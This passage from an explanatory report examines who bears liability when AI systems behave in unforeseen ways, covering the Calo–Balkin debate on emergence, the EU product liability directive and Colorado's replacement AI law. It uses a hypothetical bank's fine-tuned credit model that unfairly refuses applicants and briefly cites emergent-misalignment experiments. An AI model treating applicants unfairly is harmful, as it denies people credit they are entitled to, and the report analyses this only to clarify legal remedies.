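Meeting these duties does not settle who pays when someone is harmed. Negligence commonly depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that robots would make this harder to judge, because they increasingly behave in useful ways that neither their designers nor their users anticipate. Courts could then face victims with nobody clearly at fault. Calo uses "emergence" to mean behaviour that was neither designed nor predicted.

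Replying in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin agreed that unpredictable behaviour would strain existing law, and added that many people may contribute to a single system. But he objected to treating emergence as an essential feature of the technology. He argued that the legal problem depends on how people use the technology, and that the law's task is to divide rights and responsibilities among those people.

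Balkin's approach works better in the lender's case. Nobody may be able to predict which applicants a fine-tuned model will treat unfairly, but unfair treatment is a foreseeable kind of harm from any credit-scoring system. Calo's problem is more serious when the kind of harm is new.

The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes foreseeability less important. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

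One of the defences also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer can escape liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself failed to predict the defect. The published experiments on emergent misalignment make the defence much harder to use for that kind of defect.

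A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as a manufacturer. The bank could therefore take on this liability by fine-tuning its system.

But the directive would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. The applicant would have to rely on other law, such as data protection, discrimination or negligence. Calo's problem remains in a negligence claim, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. The problem matters less in a claim of indirect discrimination by race or sex, because EU law does not require the applicant to show that the bank intended or foresaw the effect.

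### Colorado's narrower approach

Colorado once came closest to the EU's approach among US states, but it replaced its 2024 AI law before the law took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

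Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the law's focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy group EPIC, explains that people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. But many industries likely to use such tools are exempt, so a lender would first have to check whether the law covers it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

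Human review can correct an unfair refusal whatever caused it, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which meaning of "emergent" applies. But individual reviews are much less likely to reveal a pattern. If 5% of the 400 newly refused applicants in the earlier example asked for a review, the bank would see 20 cases, and each might have its own plausible explanation. Comparing all decisions before and after the update would be far more informative, and monitoring under the EU Act is more likely to prompt that comparison than a right to individual review is.

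SB 26-189 applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Enforcement in Colorado will probably start later, because the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law and the resulting court stay also covers the new one. LawFuel reported in June that the stay would last until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company is to file within 28 days of the state finalising its rules. Enforcement was still suspended in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), and the rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October.

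The attorney general's office has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this statement does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The policy also has a drawback for people refused a loan, because a violation that stems from undesigned behaviour is rarely intentional and so is unlikely to be among the first cases the office pursues.
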